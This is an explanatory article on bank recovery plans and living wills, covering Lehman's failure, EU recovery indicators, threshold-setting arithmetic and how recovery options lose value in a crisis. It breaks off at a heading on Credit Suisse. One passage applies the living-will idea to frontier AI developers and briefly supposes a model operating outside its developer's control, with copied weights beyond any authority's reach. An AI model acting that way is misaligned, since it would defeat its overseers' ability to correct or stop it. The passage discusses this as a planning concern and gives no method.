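# Recovery plans and living wills: planning from assumed failure in banks and frontier AI developers

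## What are recovery plans and living wills, and why must banks write them?

A recovery plan is a bank's plan for restoring itself to health under severe stress, before it fails. A resolution plan, or living will, is a plan for restructuring or winding down a failed bank while its essential services continue. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, defines resolution in its review *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) as managing a failing financial institution with as little harm as possible to the financial system and public funds. Large banks have had to plan for both stages since the 2008 financial crisis, and much of the reason is how one firm went bankrupt.

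### The Lehman bankruptcy

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. It had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price). Creditors later filed about $1.2 trillion of claims. In *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, Fleming and Sarkar of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York trace part of the disorder to a lack of preparation. At the beginning of 2008, Lehman was still buying back its own shares, spending cash it might soon need. In August it decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers. It hired them on September 10, and work on the filing began the next day.

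Lehman's managers deliberately delayed planning for bankruptcy because they were still talking to possible investors and thought that such planning would be a self-fulfilling prophecy. At the very end, Lehman did start on a wind-down plan. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2011), the US agency that insures deposits and handles failed banks, the plan allowed six months and counted on help from the New York Fed. On September 14 the New York Fed told Lehman that there would be no funding unless Barclays, the last possible buyer, went through with a purchase. Barclays could not get approval from the British authorities in time, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 the next morning.

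Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported that the abruptness of the filing may have cost Lehman's estate as much as $75 billion. Part of that loss is in dispute. Fleming and Sarkar mention a view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because trading partners had at first overstated their claims and the court later overturned some of them. *The failure resolution of Lehman Brothers* gives creditors' recovery rate as 28 percent, below the historical average for comparable firms.

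One creditor was the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, which many savers treat much like a bank account. It held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. Within two days, its investors asked for about $40 billion back, and the fund had to cut its share price from the usual $1 to 97 cents. Over the rest of that week, investors withdrew about $310 billion from US money market funds, 15 percent of the total, and the Treasury eventually announced a temporary guarantee for the funds.

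Other firms in trouble that year found a buyer or government support. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns in March. On September 7 the US authorities took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest companies in the mortgage market. Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and the day after Lehman's filing the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* argues that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would also have defaulted if the Fed had not let them become bank holding companies with access to its lending. Lehman could perhaps have been rescued too, but Bank of America wanted the government to cover losses on $65–67 billion of Lehman's assets, which the Treasury had already ruled out.

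Officials had now seen both options. They could rescue a failing firm with public money, which protects its creditors but gives the next firm's creditors reason to expect the same. Alternatively, they could leave the firm to a bankruptcy court and accept the consequences for everyone who had lent to it or to similar firms.

In 2011 the FDIC argued that new legal powers and advance planning would have created a third option for Lehman. The bank had about $20 billion of shareholders' money and $15 billion of subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debts. If its doubtful assets had lost $40 billion, these would have absorbed the first $35 billion. The other creditors would have shared the remaining $5 billion loss and recovered about 97 cents on the dollar. American Banker reported that the FDIC attributed this recovery mainly to having time to plan, let buyers inspect the books and run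 a proper auction.

That estimate warrants some caution because the FDIC was assessing the value of its own new powers. *Bankruptcy Not Bailout* (2012), a book on reformed bankruptcy as the alternative, objects that the estimate rests on many overoptimistic assumptions. The result depends partly on the size of the loss. Lehman's other debts came to roughly $175 billion. If $70 billion of bad assets, the most that potential buyers had identified, had become worthless, those creditors would have received about 80 cents on the dollar. That is still far more than 28 cents, but it also assumes that the rest of the business kept its value.

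### Running short of capital and running out of cash

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it never has to pay back, chiefly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of loans and securities, funded by $92 billion from depositors and lenders and $8 billion from shareholders. If it loses $5 billion on its loans, its capital falls to $3 billion and it can still cover every deposit. If it loses $9 billion, it owes more than it owns and is insolvent in the balance-sheet sense.

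Regulators pay most attention to the best-quality capital, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. They express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts in full and a safe government bond counts for little or nothing. If the bank in the example has $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and all its capital is CET1, its CET1 ratio starts at 16 percent.

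Liquidity is a different matter. It is the bank's ability to pay what falls due today, with cash or with assets that it can turn into cash at once. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so a bank whose loans are all perfectly good can still be unable to pay if enough depositors and lenders want their money in the same week. The standard measure is the liquidity coverage ratio:

$$\text{LCR} = \frac{\text{high-quality liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflows over 30 days of stress}}$$

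The usual minimum is 100 percent, enough to cover a month of outflows under regulators' stress assumptions. A faster run than regulators assumed will exhaust the buffer sooner.

Lehman reported around $20 billion of equity just before it filed for bankruptcy. Potential buyers' views of its property assets cast doubt on some of that equity, but the firm failed because it lost its funding. Trading partners withdrew short-term loans and demanded more collateral. The tri-party repo market (short-term loans against securities, arranged through a clearing bank), an important source of funding for Lehman's US brokerage, supplied $80 billion at the end of May 2008 but only $650 million on September 19. A bank can lose its funding even while it meets every capital rule. In March 2023, according to the Financial Stability Board, the Swiss supervisor judged Credit Suisse non-viable on liquidity grounds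 while its capital ratios were still above requirements.

Shortages of cash and capital worsen each other. A bank that needs cash has to sell assets quickly and at poor prices, and the losses reduce its capital. Doubts about its capital, in turn, drive lenders away. Raising capital by selling a business or issuing shares can take months, but a bank facing a run may have only hours. The US rule on living wills, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019), covers both shortages in its definition of "material financial distress". A company meets the definition if losses are likely to use up substantially all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, if its assets are or are likely to be worth less than its debts, or if it is or is likely to be unable to pay its obligations in the normal course of business.

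### From normal business to resolution

After Lehman Brothers collapsed, governments agreed on a common outline for handling a failing bank. It is set out in the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), whose twelve core provisions date from October 2011 and have not changed. G20 leaders endorsed them the following month.

In normal business, the bank keeps its capital and liquidity above the required levels and revises its plans, which the Key Attributes require at least once a year. Recovery begins when stress becomes severe. In practice, a recovery indicator, a measured quantity such as the CET1 ratio, crosses a preset threshold, and management has to decide whether to use any of the options in its recovery plan, such as selling a subsidiary or issuing new shares. The bank's management and shareholders stay the same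 throughout.

If those measures fail or come too late, the bank reaches the point of non-viability, where it can no longer carry on and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. Control then passes to a resolution authority, a public body with powers that no ordinary creditor has. The authority can dismiss the management and override the shareholders. It can also move the healthy business to a buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank, or carry out a bail-in, which writes off the old shares and turns debt into new ones.

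The Key Attributes call for this step before the bank is insolvent on its balance sheet and before all its equity is gone. As in the Lehman arithmetic, any remaining equity will absorb losses that would otherwise reach creditors. But this means the state takes a company from its shareholders while it still has some value on paper, so the standard also calls for clear criteria for non-viability.

Failing banks do not always go through the stages in order. The FDIC normally starts its final preparations 90 to 100 days before it takes over a bank, but it has much less time when the cause is a shortage of cash. A run can make a bank non-viable when it had seemed to be operating normally, before its recovery plan has had a chance to work.

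Who writes each plan, and who sets it in motion, depends partly on the country:

| Plan | Who writes it | Who sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | The bank | The bank's management |
| Resolution plan in the European Union | The resolution authority, using information from the bank | The authorities, once they find the bank failing or likely to fail |
| Resolution plan in the United States under section 165(d) | The bank's parent company | The parent company, by filing for bankruptcy; the government can use special liquidation powers instead |

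### The laws behind the plans

The Key Attributes are not binding until a country writes them into its own law. The United States had already required resolution plans in section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires each company it covers to report its plan for "rapid and orderly resolution" to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The plan must fully describe the company's ownership structure, assets, liabilities and contractual obligations, and include a way of finding out to whom the company has pledged its collateral. Congress first applied this requirement to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018.

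The largest banks file every two years and the others every three years, according to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (September 29, 2026) announced the regulators' responses to plans the banks filed in October 2025.

The European Union took longer, and its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive became law only in 2014. Hamilton (2013), in *Financial Stability Board proposes guidance for resolution regimes and principles for information*, named it alongside the American law as an example of the new regimes in August 2013, when it was still a proposal. The directive requires banks to write recovery plans and makes public authorities responsible for resolution planning, as do the Key Attributes.

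The US practice of having companies write their own resolution plans has critics. A company knows its business better than any agency does, but it is planning for a time when its managers will probably have gone, and section 165(d) states that the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver. The debate is most active over a separate FDIC rule, which requires plans from insured banks themselves rather than their parent companies. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, reports that Jonathan Gould, who heads another US bank regulator and sits on the FDIC's board, has questioned whether parts of these plans require banks to do the FDIC's work. On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to drop the failure scenario and the resolution strategy from the plans. Banks would mainly supply the facts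 the FDIC needs to run or sell a failed bank, and the FDIC would develop the strategy.

### Taking failure as given

Most bank regulation, including capital requirements, liquidity requirements and routine supervision, tries to make failure less likely. When a bank writes a resolution plan, it plans from assumed failure. It supposes that these safeguards have not worked and identifies what must already be in place on the day it fails. Recovery planning applies the same method one stage earlier, when the bank is under severe stress but might still survive.

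Because the plan assumes the bank has failed, it doesn't need to estimate the probability of failure. The cause also matters less, because many of the needs are the same whatever brought the bank down. The Key Attributes call for a list of the functions that must not stop, and for service contracts that a supplier cannot cancel just because the bank has entered resolution. A bank should also be able to produce essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours. Nobody can arrange these things over a weekend. Lehman's last-minute plan assumed that the firm would fail but still depended on a rescuer, so it became useless when the New York Fed declined to be one.

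Lehman also shows why governments made the plans compulsory. A firm that chooses to plan for bankruptcy signals to its lenders that it is worried, but filing a plan sends no such signal when every large bank has to do it. A firm's owners also have too little reason to pay for planning that mostly protects other people, such as savers in a money market fund. Regulators also hope the plans will make creditors lend more carefully long before any failure, but this will happen only if creditors believe that a bank can be wound down at their expense.

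Writers on AI have taken an interest in living wills because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have so far focused most of their published safety planning on prevention. Several have a safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Such a framework is closer to a bank's capital requirement than to a living will. A developer's equivalent of a living will would set out what happens after a safety failure, meaning that a model causes severe harm despite its safeguards, is about to do so, or operates outside the developer's control. Frontier developers resemble banks in some respects. A few firms could do harm that falls largely on outsiders, many customers rely on their services daily, and a developer that plans openly for disaster may fear looking less safe than its rivals. But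 a failed model is very different from a failed bank. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can run and alter, and no authority can take over a copy it cannot find.

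## When does a recovery plan tell a bank to act?

Raising capital is slow, so a bank that waits until it has broken a capital requirement has probably waited too long. Recovery indicators are meant to start the discussion about whether to act before then. In the European Union, each bank picks its own indicators and thresholds, and its supervisor has to agree to them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, sets the minimum requirements. The current rules are in the EBA's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), which replaced a 2015 version in February 2022.

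### What a bank has to watch

Every recovery plan must have indicators for capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality. A bank must also include market-based and macroeconomic indicators unless it can convince its supervisor that they are irrelevant to its business. The minimum list looks like this:

| Category | Status | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Mandatory | CET1 ratio; total capital ratio; leverage ratio (capital against total exposures, without risk weights); capital and debt available for a bail-in (MREL and TLAC) |
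| Liquidity | Mandatory | Liquidity coverage ratio; net stable funding ratio (the same idea over a one-year horizon); unpledged assets that the central bank accepts as collateral; liquidity position |
| Profitability | Mandatory | Return on assets or on equity; significant operational losses, for example from fraud |
| Asset quality | Mandatory | Growth of non-performing loans, which borrowers are failing to repay; provisions as a share of those loans |
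| Market-based | Presumed | Rating downgrade or negative review; cost of insuring the bank's debt against default; share price |
| Macroeconomic | Presumed | Change in GDP; cost of insuring government debt against default |

A bank can drop an indicator that doesn't suit it. It should replace it with a more suitable one from the same category if possible, and it must keep at least one in each mandatory category. Most banks go beyond the minimum. The average bank directly supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) had about 18 indicators in its 2018 plan, up from about 14 a year earlier, according to the ECB's *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans*.

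The Financial Stability Board's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) mentions warnings that aren't numerical, such as trading partners asking for early repayment and the unexpected loss of senior managers. It also advises against having too many triggers to manage.

The 2021 revision added three indicators to the minimum list and made one optional. The first new indicator covers MREL and TLAC, which require banks to hold enough capital and suitable debt for a bail-in. The EBA added it because authorities had set binding targets since 2015. The other two measure liquidity. One is the stock of unpledged assets that a central bank would lend against, and the other is the "liquidity position", which counts sources of cash that the liquidity coverage ratio leaves out. The EBA made the cost of wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed from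 professional investors, optional because many banks hardly borrow that way.

A banking association objected to the MREL indicator in its *Response to consultation on draft revised Guidelines on recovery plans indicators*, arguing that a healthy bank can miss its MREL target because markets are closed when it has to replace maturing debt. The EBA kept the indicator and replied that a bank can explain such a breach and take no action.

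### From a breach to a decision

Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio falls below its threshold on a Monday. The bank should already have had some warning, because the guidelines ask for a "traffic light" system with warning levels ahead of the threshold. It must alert its management body, usually the board, within one business day, by the end of Tuesday. It then has one more business day, until the end of Wednesday, to notify its supervisor.

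The board assesses the situation and decides whether to use the recovery plan. If it decides to act, it sends the supervisor a list of credible options and a timetable for repairing the breach. It may choose an option that is not in the plan. If it decides not to act, it must give its reasons and, where appropriate, show how the indicator can recover without special measures.

The two-day timetable covers only the alert and the notice. The guidelines call for the decision itself to be made "promptly", and a separate EU regulation requires each bank to set its own time limit in its plan. The bank makes the final decision to activate the plan, but while it deliberates, the supervisor checks that the discussion is taking place at the right level and that the reasoning is sound. The supervisor can also ask for the values of every indicator at least once a month, and more often in a crisis.

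The 2015 guidelines had no such deadlines, and the EBA was concerned that some banks would wait too long before telling anyone. The banking association called the new timetable "very tight" and asked for more time for slow-moving indicators, pointing out that macroeconomic figures are public and affect all banks in much the same way. The EBA refused to rank the indicators. The banks seem to have the better argument on GDP, since a supervisor learns nothing from being told a published number, although it might learn something from how the bank intends to respond.

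### How high to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how fast the bank is losing capital and how long it needs to respond. Suppose its capital ratio falls by $L$ percentage points a month. The managers need $t_d$ months to decide on a recovery option and $t_e$ months to execute it. If the ratio is at the threshold $T$ when the alarm goes off, it will have fallen to $T - L(t_d + t_e)$ by the time the new capital arrives. The bank needs that figure to be at least its minimum requirement $R$, so the lowest threshold that works is:

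$$T = R + L \times (t_d + t_e)$$

An invented bank has a 10 percent requirement and is losing 0.4 points a month. It needs one month to decide and five to sell a subsidiary, so its threshold should be 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 12.4 percent. A threshold of 10.5 percent, though above the legal minimum, would leave the bank at 10 percent in a little over five weeks and at 8.1 percent when the sale closed. The estimate of the loss rate matters just as much. If losses turn out to be 0.8 points a month, a threshold of 12.4 percent gives the bank three months instead of the six it needs.

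The EBA guidelines tell banks to consider the pace of deterioration, how long each option would take and how complex it would be to carry out, though they do not contain this formula. The same arithmetic applies to any threshold that must leave time for a response, including the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks.

The formula does not account for how much capital the recovery option adds. In the example, the bank is exactly at its minimum when the sale closes. If the sale adds only one percentage point of capital and the losses continue, the bank is back at 10 percent ten or eleven weeks later. This is one reason the guidelines call for higher thresholds at banks with a small overall recovery capacity, which is the total improvement their options could achieve. Options can also lose value as the crisis goes on. Investors are less willing to buy new shares in a bank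 that is about to breach its requirements, so a bank that relies on selling shares needs an extra margin.

Capital buffers, which regulators require banks to hold on top of the minimum, complicate the choice of $R$. A bank may run its buffer down under stress, but it then faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. If the example bank's buffer is 2.5 points, it extends up to 12.5 percent, so the 12.4 percent threshold falls just inside it. Under the guidelines, the threshold should generally be above the buffer. They allow an exception if the bank can show that its options still work after it has used up part or all of the buffer.

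A liquidity run is much harder to plan for. A bank with €21 billion of liquid assets and €20 billion of expected net outflows over 30 days of stress has a liquidity coverage ratio of 105 percent. At the pace regulators assume, those assets would last about a month. If customers withdraw €5 billion a day, the assets last about four days, and the bank can spend two of those days alerting its board and notifying its supervisor without missing a deadline.

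A higher threshold would not solve this. The ECB's *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks' recovery plans* (2021) reports that banks needed three months by their own assumptions to raise half of the planned liquidity, and six months under pandemic conditions. At €5 billion a day, three months of withdrawals would total around €450 billion, more than twenty times the invented bank's liquid assets. In a run, a bank needs an option that works within hours, such as borrowing from the central bank against assets it has already prepared as collateral. The new indicator for unpledged assets at least shows how much of that option is left.

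### Why the EBA revised its rules

By 2021 supervisors had several years of recovery plans to examine, and the EBA had asked them how the indicators performed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The EBA concluded that indicators often triggered too late or were not forward-looking, and that banks often set thresholds too close to the legal minimum.

The ECB's benchmarking shows roughly how close. In the 2017 plans, a third of banks had set their CET1 threshold within or below their capital buffers. The share fell to 18 percent in the 2018 plans, after pressure from the ECB. About half of the banks in 2018 had a liquidity coverage threshold above 100 percent but no higher than 105 percent. In the invented run above, the difference between 100 and 105 percent is €1 billion, or a fifth of one day's withdrawals.

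The pandemic showed that recovery plan indicators can respond too late. In July 2020 forecasters expected the euro area economy to have shrunk by more than 12 percent in the second quarter, but by August 31 only 28 percent of the large banks had reported a breach of a macroeconomic indicator to the ECB. This was partly because statistical offices publish GDP figures with a delay, which no choice of threshold can fix. Rating downgrades also came late. The Financial Stability Board had already warned in 2013 against linking triggers to lagging measures, however the bank calibrates them.

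It is therefore a little odd that GDP is still on the minimum list. The EBA did tell banks to include forward-looking indicators, and suggested watching how fast a measure is changing as well as its level. A bank whose capital ratio drops from 16 to 14 percent in a month may be in more danger than one that has been at 13 percent for years.

During the pandemic, authorities temporarily relaxed some capital and liquidity requirements so that banks could keep lending. A bank that ties its threshold to a requirement might want to lower the threshold when the requirement falls. Under the 2021 guidelines, this does not happen automatically, because the EBA reasoned that temporary relief does not reduce the stress a bank is under. A bank can still ask its supervisor to approve a lower threshold if it has a good case.

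The banking association's more basic objection was that regulators tell banks their buffers are meant to be used in a crisis, yet a threshold above the buffers means any bank using them may already be in recovery. It thought earlier warnings gave managers enough time, so the final threshold could be at or even below the legal requirement. The EBA answered that a breach only obliges a bank to consider its position, and so should not discourage it from using its buffers. That seems right as long as a breach leads only to a conversation with the supervisor. If investors learned of breaches and took them as a sign of trouble, a threshold above the buffers would work much like a higher capital requirement.

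### Should a breach force the bank to act?

European law lets a bank decide whether to act on its recovery plan. Article 9 of *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, allows managers to use the plan before any indicator reaches its threshold, and to do nothing after a breach if they think action is inappropriate. In both cases they must tell the supervisor without delay. The Financial Stability Board goes slightly further and recommends a presumption that the bank will act, but it rejects automatic action.

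One argument for discretion is that indicators give false alarms, and a bank that has to sell a good business because of a temporary dip will be weaker. The other argument is that an automatic trigger could cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. If everyone knew that a capital ratio of 12.4 percent forces a bank to issue shares, shareholders would have a reason to sell at 12.6 percent, before the new shares dilute theirs. Their selling would lower the share price and make the new shares harder to issue. The Financial Stability Board mentions counterproductive market reactions as a reason for flexibility.

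A bank with discretion over when to act may wait too long, as Lehman did with its bankruptcy planning. Credit Suisse's delay before its failure in 2023 shows that banks can still be tempted to wait, despite the reforms. Supervisors also delay, because they may hope that a bank will recover and because closing one is unpopular.

Regulators acted too slowly against failing lenders in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, so the US Congress tried to remove some of their discretion. Its 1991 "prompt corrective action" rules sort banks into five categories by their capital and require supervisors to take harsher steps as capital falls. An undercapitalized bank must produce a plan to restore its capital. A bank whose tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets is "critically undercapitalized", and regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. Unlike a recovery plan, these rules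 mainly bind the supervisor, but they are the best available test of automatic triggers.

The results were poor. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were still open at the end of the period with adequate capital and off the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the rules. The median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 percent for those that had not. GAO found no statistically significant difference after controlling for the banks' financial condition.

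This comparison may understate the benefit, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and a bank that survives for this reason does not appear in the figures. The officials also said the 90-day rule gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. But some people in the industry thought the rules deter investors, who fear losing their whole investment if the bank is closed soon after they put money in.

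Much of the trouble came from using capital as the trigger. Capital is one of the last things to deteriorate, because bad loans reduce it only once the bank recognizes the losses. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. GAO built a model that also used earnings, bad loans, liquidity and unstable funding. For early 2008, the average estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rules, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

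That would have been a useful warning, but at a risk of 20 percent, four out of five such banks survive the year. A rule that closed banks or forced sales at this level would mostly affect banks that were not going to fail. Because the early signals are uncertain and the reliable ones arrive late, it makes sense to attach mild consequences to the early signals, such as an alert and a compulsory explanation, and to save drastic ones for the reliable signals.

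Supervisors who could act earlier did not do much better than the automatic rules. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or triggered the rules.

The same thing happened in 2023. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022, so prompt corrective action did not apply. Other signs were plain. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134 percent, against a median of 33 percent at comparable banks. Supervisors had raised concerns at both banks for years. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that the San Francisco Fed began an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August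 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed the following March. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed.

These delays may look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo (2026) points out that the purpose of bank supervision is so vague that people can partly blame supervisors for almost any failure. Still, the watch lists of 2008 and the open enforcement case of 2022 show that supervisors had seen a problem.

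Since 2011, GAO has recommended triggers based on something other than capital. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes a ratio based on bad loans and other non-performing assets. This would have suited the 2008 crisis, but it would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose problems were rising interest rates and uninsured deposits. Any fixed trigger can miss some kinds of trouble, which is an argument for having several. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's recommendation, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own procedures for escalating concerns.

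Another US regulator has moved away from formal triggers altogether. In spring 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The guidelines had called for triggers and escalation procedures similar to the European ones. The OCC argued that the plans depend so heavily on imagined scenarios that they are unlikely to help in a real crisis, and that managers should be free to respond to events as they arise. It expects the change to save the 21 affected banks a total of about $20 million a year.

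The bank failures of 2023, which critics of the withdrawal cited, are weak evidence about the OCC's guidelines because the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC supervised Signature. But the OCC had little evidence of its own. When commenters asked for data showing that the plans were useless, it referred to its supervisory observations and expert judgment.

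## Do a bank's recovery options still work when they are needed?

A bank that decides to act after a breach turns to the options in its recovery plan. It has estimated how much capital or cash each option would raise, but usually in calmer times. In a crisis, buyers may not pay the assumed price, and managers may not want to carry out the options they planned.

### The usual options

The large euro area banks listed an average of 27 recovery options each in their 2019 plans, up from 22 a year earlier, according to the ECB. Most are versions of a few basic actions. A bank can issue new shares, sell a subsidiary, or shrink its balance sheet by selling loans and making fewer new ones. It can cancel dividends and bonuses. If it needs cash, it can borrow from professional investors, or from the central bank against collateral.

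The ECB's *Report on recovery plans* (2018) sets out what a bank should state for each option. The bank should estimate the gain in capital and liquidity, preferably as a range from worst case to best case, and how long the option would take to prepare and to have an effect. It should list the obstacles, such as a shareholder vote or computer systems that a subsidiary shares with the rest of the group, and describe the side effects on critical functions, future profits and other firms. For a sale, the bank should also identify likely buyers, at least by type, and check that it could give them the information they need in time.

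The ECB does not accept an unsupported claim that an option is feasible, and a bank may not dismiss an option just because it would change the nature of the business. Borrowing from the central bank counts only if it uses the standard facilities, so emergency loans, which a central bank can refuse, are excluded.

An option can raise the CET1 ratio by adding capital, by removing risk-weighted assets, or both. If a bank has capital $C$ and risk-weighted assets $W$, and an option adds $\Delta C$ of capital and removes $\Delta W$ of assets, then:

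$$\text{gain} = \frac{C + \Delta C}{W - \Delta W} - \frac{C}{W}$$

Suppose a bank's capital has fallen to the required 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, with €5 billion of capital and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. Issuing €500 million of shares adds 1.0 percentage point. Keeping €150 million that it would have paid in dividends adds 0.3 points. Selling €3.7 billion of loans at book value, the value in the bank's accounts, adds 0.8 points if the loans count in full as risk-weighted assets. The bank also has a subsidiary with a book value of €1 billion and €4 billion of risk-weighted assets. Selling it for €1.29 billion adds 1.5 points. These separate gains sum to 3.6 points.

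### From a list to overall recovery capacity

Adding up the estimated effects of a bank's recovery options usually overstates what the bank can do. In their 2017 plans, the large euro area banks assumed on average that they could raise their CET1 ratios by 13 percentage points within a year, which would roughly double those ratios under severe stress. They also expected to add 220 percentage points to their liquidity coverage ratios. The ECB suspected that these estimates were too high.

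Some options exclude each other. A bank cannot sell a loan portfolio and later securitize it (turn it into bonds for investors), yet some plans included both. One option can also make another harder. Cancelling a dividend saves money but can deter the investors a bank needs to buy its new shares. A bank may also have only a few people who know how to sell a business, yet more than 20 banks assumed they could sell seven or more subsidiaries at once.

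Banks also calculated their overall recovery capacity in many different ways, so the EBA (2023) issued guidelines to harmonize the method. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2024), reproduced them in full when it applied them to banks there. A bank starts with scenarios in which it would breach its minimum capital, leverage or liquidity requirements if it did nothing. For each scenario, it selects the options that would be available and leaves out those with little chance of success. It then adds up the capacity the remaining options provide, adjusting for conflicts between them.

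The order matters in this calculation. If the invented bank sells its loans first, the same €500 million share issue adds 1.08 points, because the bank then has fewer risk-weighted assets.

The result is a range from the least favorable scenario to the most favorable. In a fictional example that the CSSF attached to the guidelines, a bank's eight recovery options add 4.5 percentage points to its CET1 ratio in a slow, system-wide crisis, but only 3.6 when the bank also has problems of its own.

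Supervisors then make their own estimate, which can match the bank's figure or fall below it. During the consultation, banks called such reductions subjective and argued that every option in a plan should count as feasible. The EBA replied that the law already requires supervisors to check whether the options are plausible. The EBA's position seems right, since a bank has an incentive to overstate its figure.

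The time limits are more questionable. The guidelines count gains in capital over 18 months and gains in liquidity over six months, which is a very long time in a run. The EBA had proposed 12 months for capital but extended the period because selling a business can take longer. A bank losing 0.4 points a month would lose 7.2 points in 18 months, so a sale that closes near the end of the period could count in full and still come too late. Banks have to show how their capacity builds up over time, which lets a supervisor spot this.

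### Why the options lose value together

Now suppose the invented bank needs its options during a system-wide crisis:

| Option | Gain in the plan (points) | Gain in the crisis (points) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the subsidiary | 1.5 | 0.6 | The price falls by about a third, to €876 million |
| Share issue | 1.0 | 0 | Nobody will buy the shares |
| Loan sales | 0.8 | 0.4 | The loans sell for 5 percent less than book value |
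| Dividend cancellation | 0.3 | 0.3 | Nothing |
| Total | 3.6 | 1.3 | |

The bank expected to reach 13.6 percent but reaches only 11.3 percent. If its requirement and buffers together come to 12.5 percent, as in the earlier example, a capacity of 3.6 points would count as "satisfactory" under the guidelines and one of 1.3 points as "weak".

Selling the loans at a 5 percent discount halves the gain in the capital ratio. At 10 percent the gain disappears, because the bank loses capital in the same proportion as it sheds assets. Any larger discount lowers the ratio.

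Prices fall this far partly because the buyers who value an asset most, typically specialists in the same business, are often short of money for the same reason as the seller. *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) defines a fire sale as a forced sale at a dislocated price. *Lecture 3 Fire Sales Assets Investment*, a set of university slides from ISEG, gives the example of a farmer who has to sell the farm to repay creditors. The neighboring farmer would make the best use of the land, but the same bad year has probably hurt both of them. The farm therefore sells at a low price to someone who values it less and might turn it into a baseball field.

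The natural buyer for a bank's subsidiary is often another bank. Three banks might each plan to sell a business to one of the others in a crisis. Each plan is reasonable if only one bank is in trouble, but if all three are, none of them will be buying. A supervisor who reads all the plans could look for this problem, which a bank can easily miss because it sees only its own.

Shleifer and Vishny discuss how forced sales can also hurt everyone else by sending asset prices into a downward spiral. They think this helps explain why the Federal Reserve's lending and asset purchases worked in the financial crisis. A central bank can buy or lend when the specialists cannot, but a bank cannot include that support in its own recovery plan.

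Cancelling a dividend still works under stress because it does not need a buyer. It may even be easier in a general crisis, when a bank that does so stands out less.

After the pandemic began, the ECB used banks' 2019 recovery plans to calculate how much less they could raise if markets closed completely. If banks could neither issue shares nor sell subsidiaries, their capacity to raise CET1 would fall by 60 percent on average, close to the 64 percent in the invented example. If they could not borrow from professional investors, their capacity to raise liquidity would fall by 27 percent. The figures don't measure what banks actually raised in 2020.

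The same plans were less diverse than 27 options might suggest. For 37.5 percent of the banks, two options supplied 80 percent of the total capacity. The ECB also found that 26 of 93 banks expected more than half of their capital capacity to come from raising new capital, and two of those relied on it entirely. A few banks could therefore have almost nothing left even if the average loss is 60 percent.

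Supervisors then assessed each option under a very severe scenario, but without assuming that markets had shut. The ECB's *Challenging banks' capacity to recover from severe crises* (2021) reports that they estimated capital recovery capacity at 15 percent less than the banks had. They disagreed with the banks' ratings for almost 30 percent of the options that the banks had called highly feasible. The banks had not allowed enough time for a quarter of the share issues and business sales examined. Cost savings and other measures under a bank's own control had the most realistic timetables. The supervisors found the options for restoring liquidity largely effective.

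### Credit Suisse from April 2022 to March 2023

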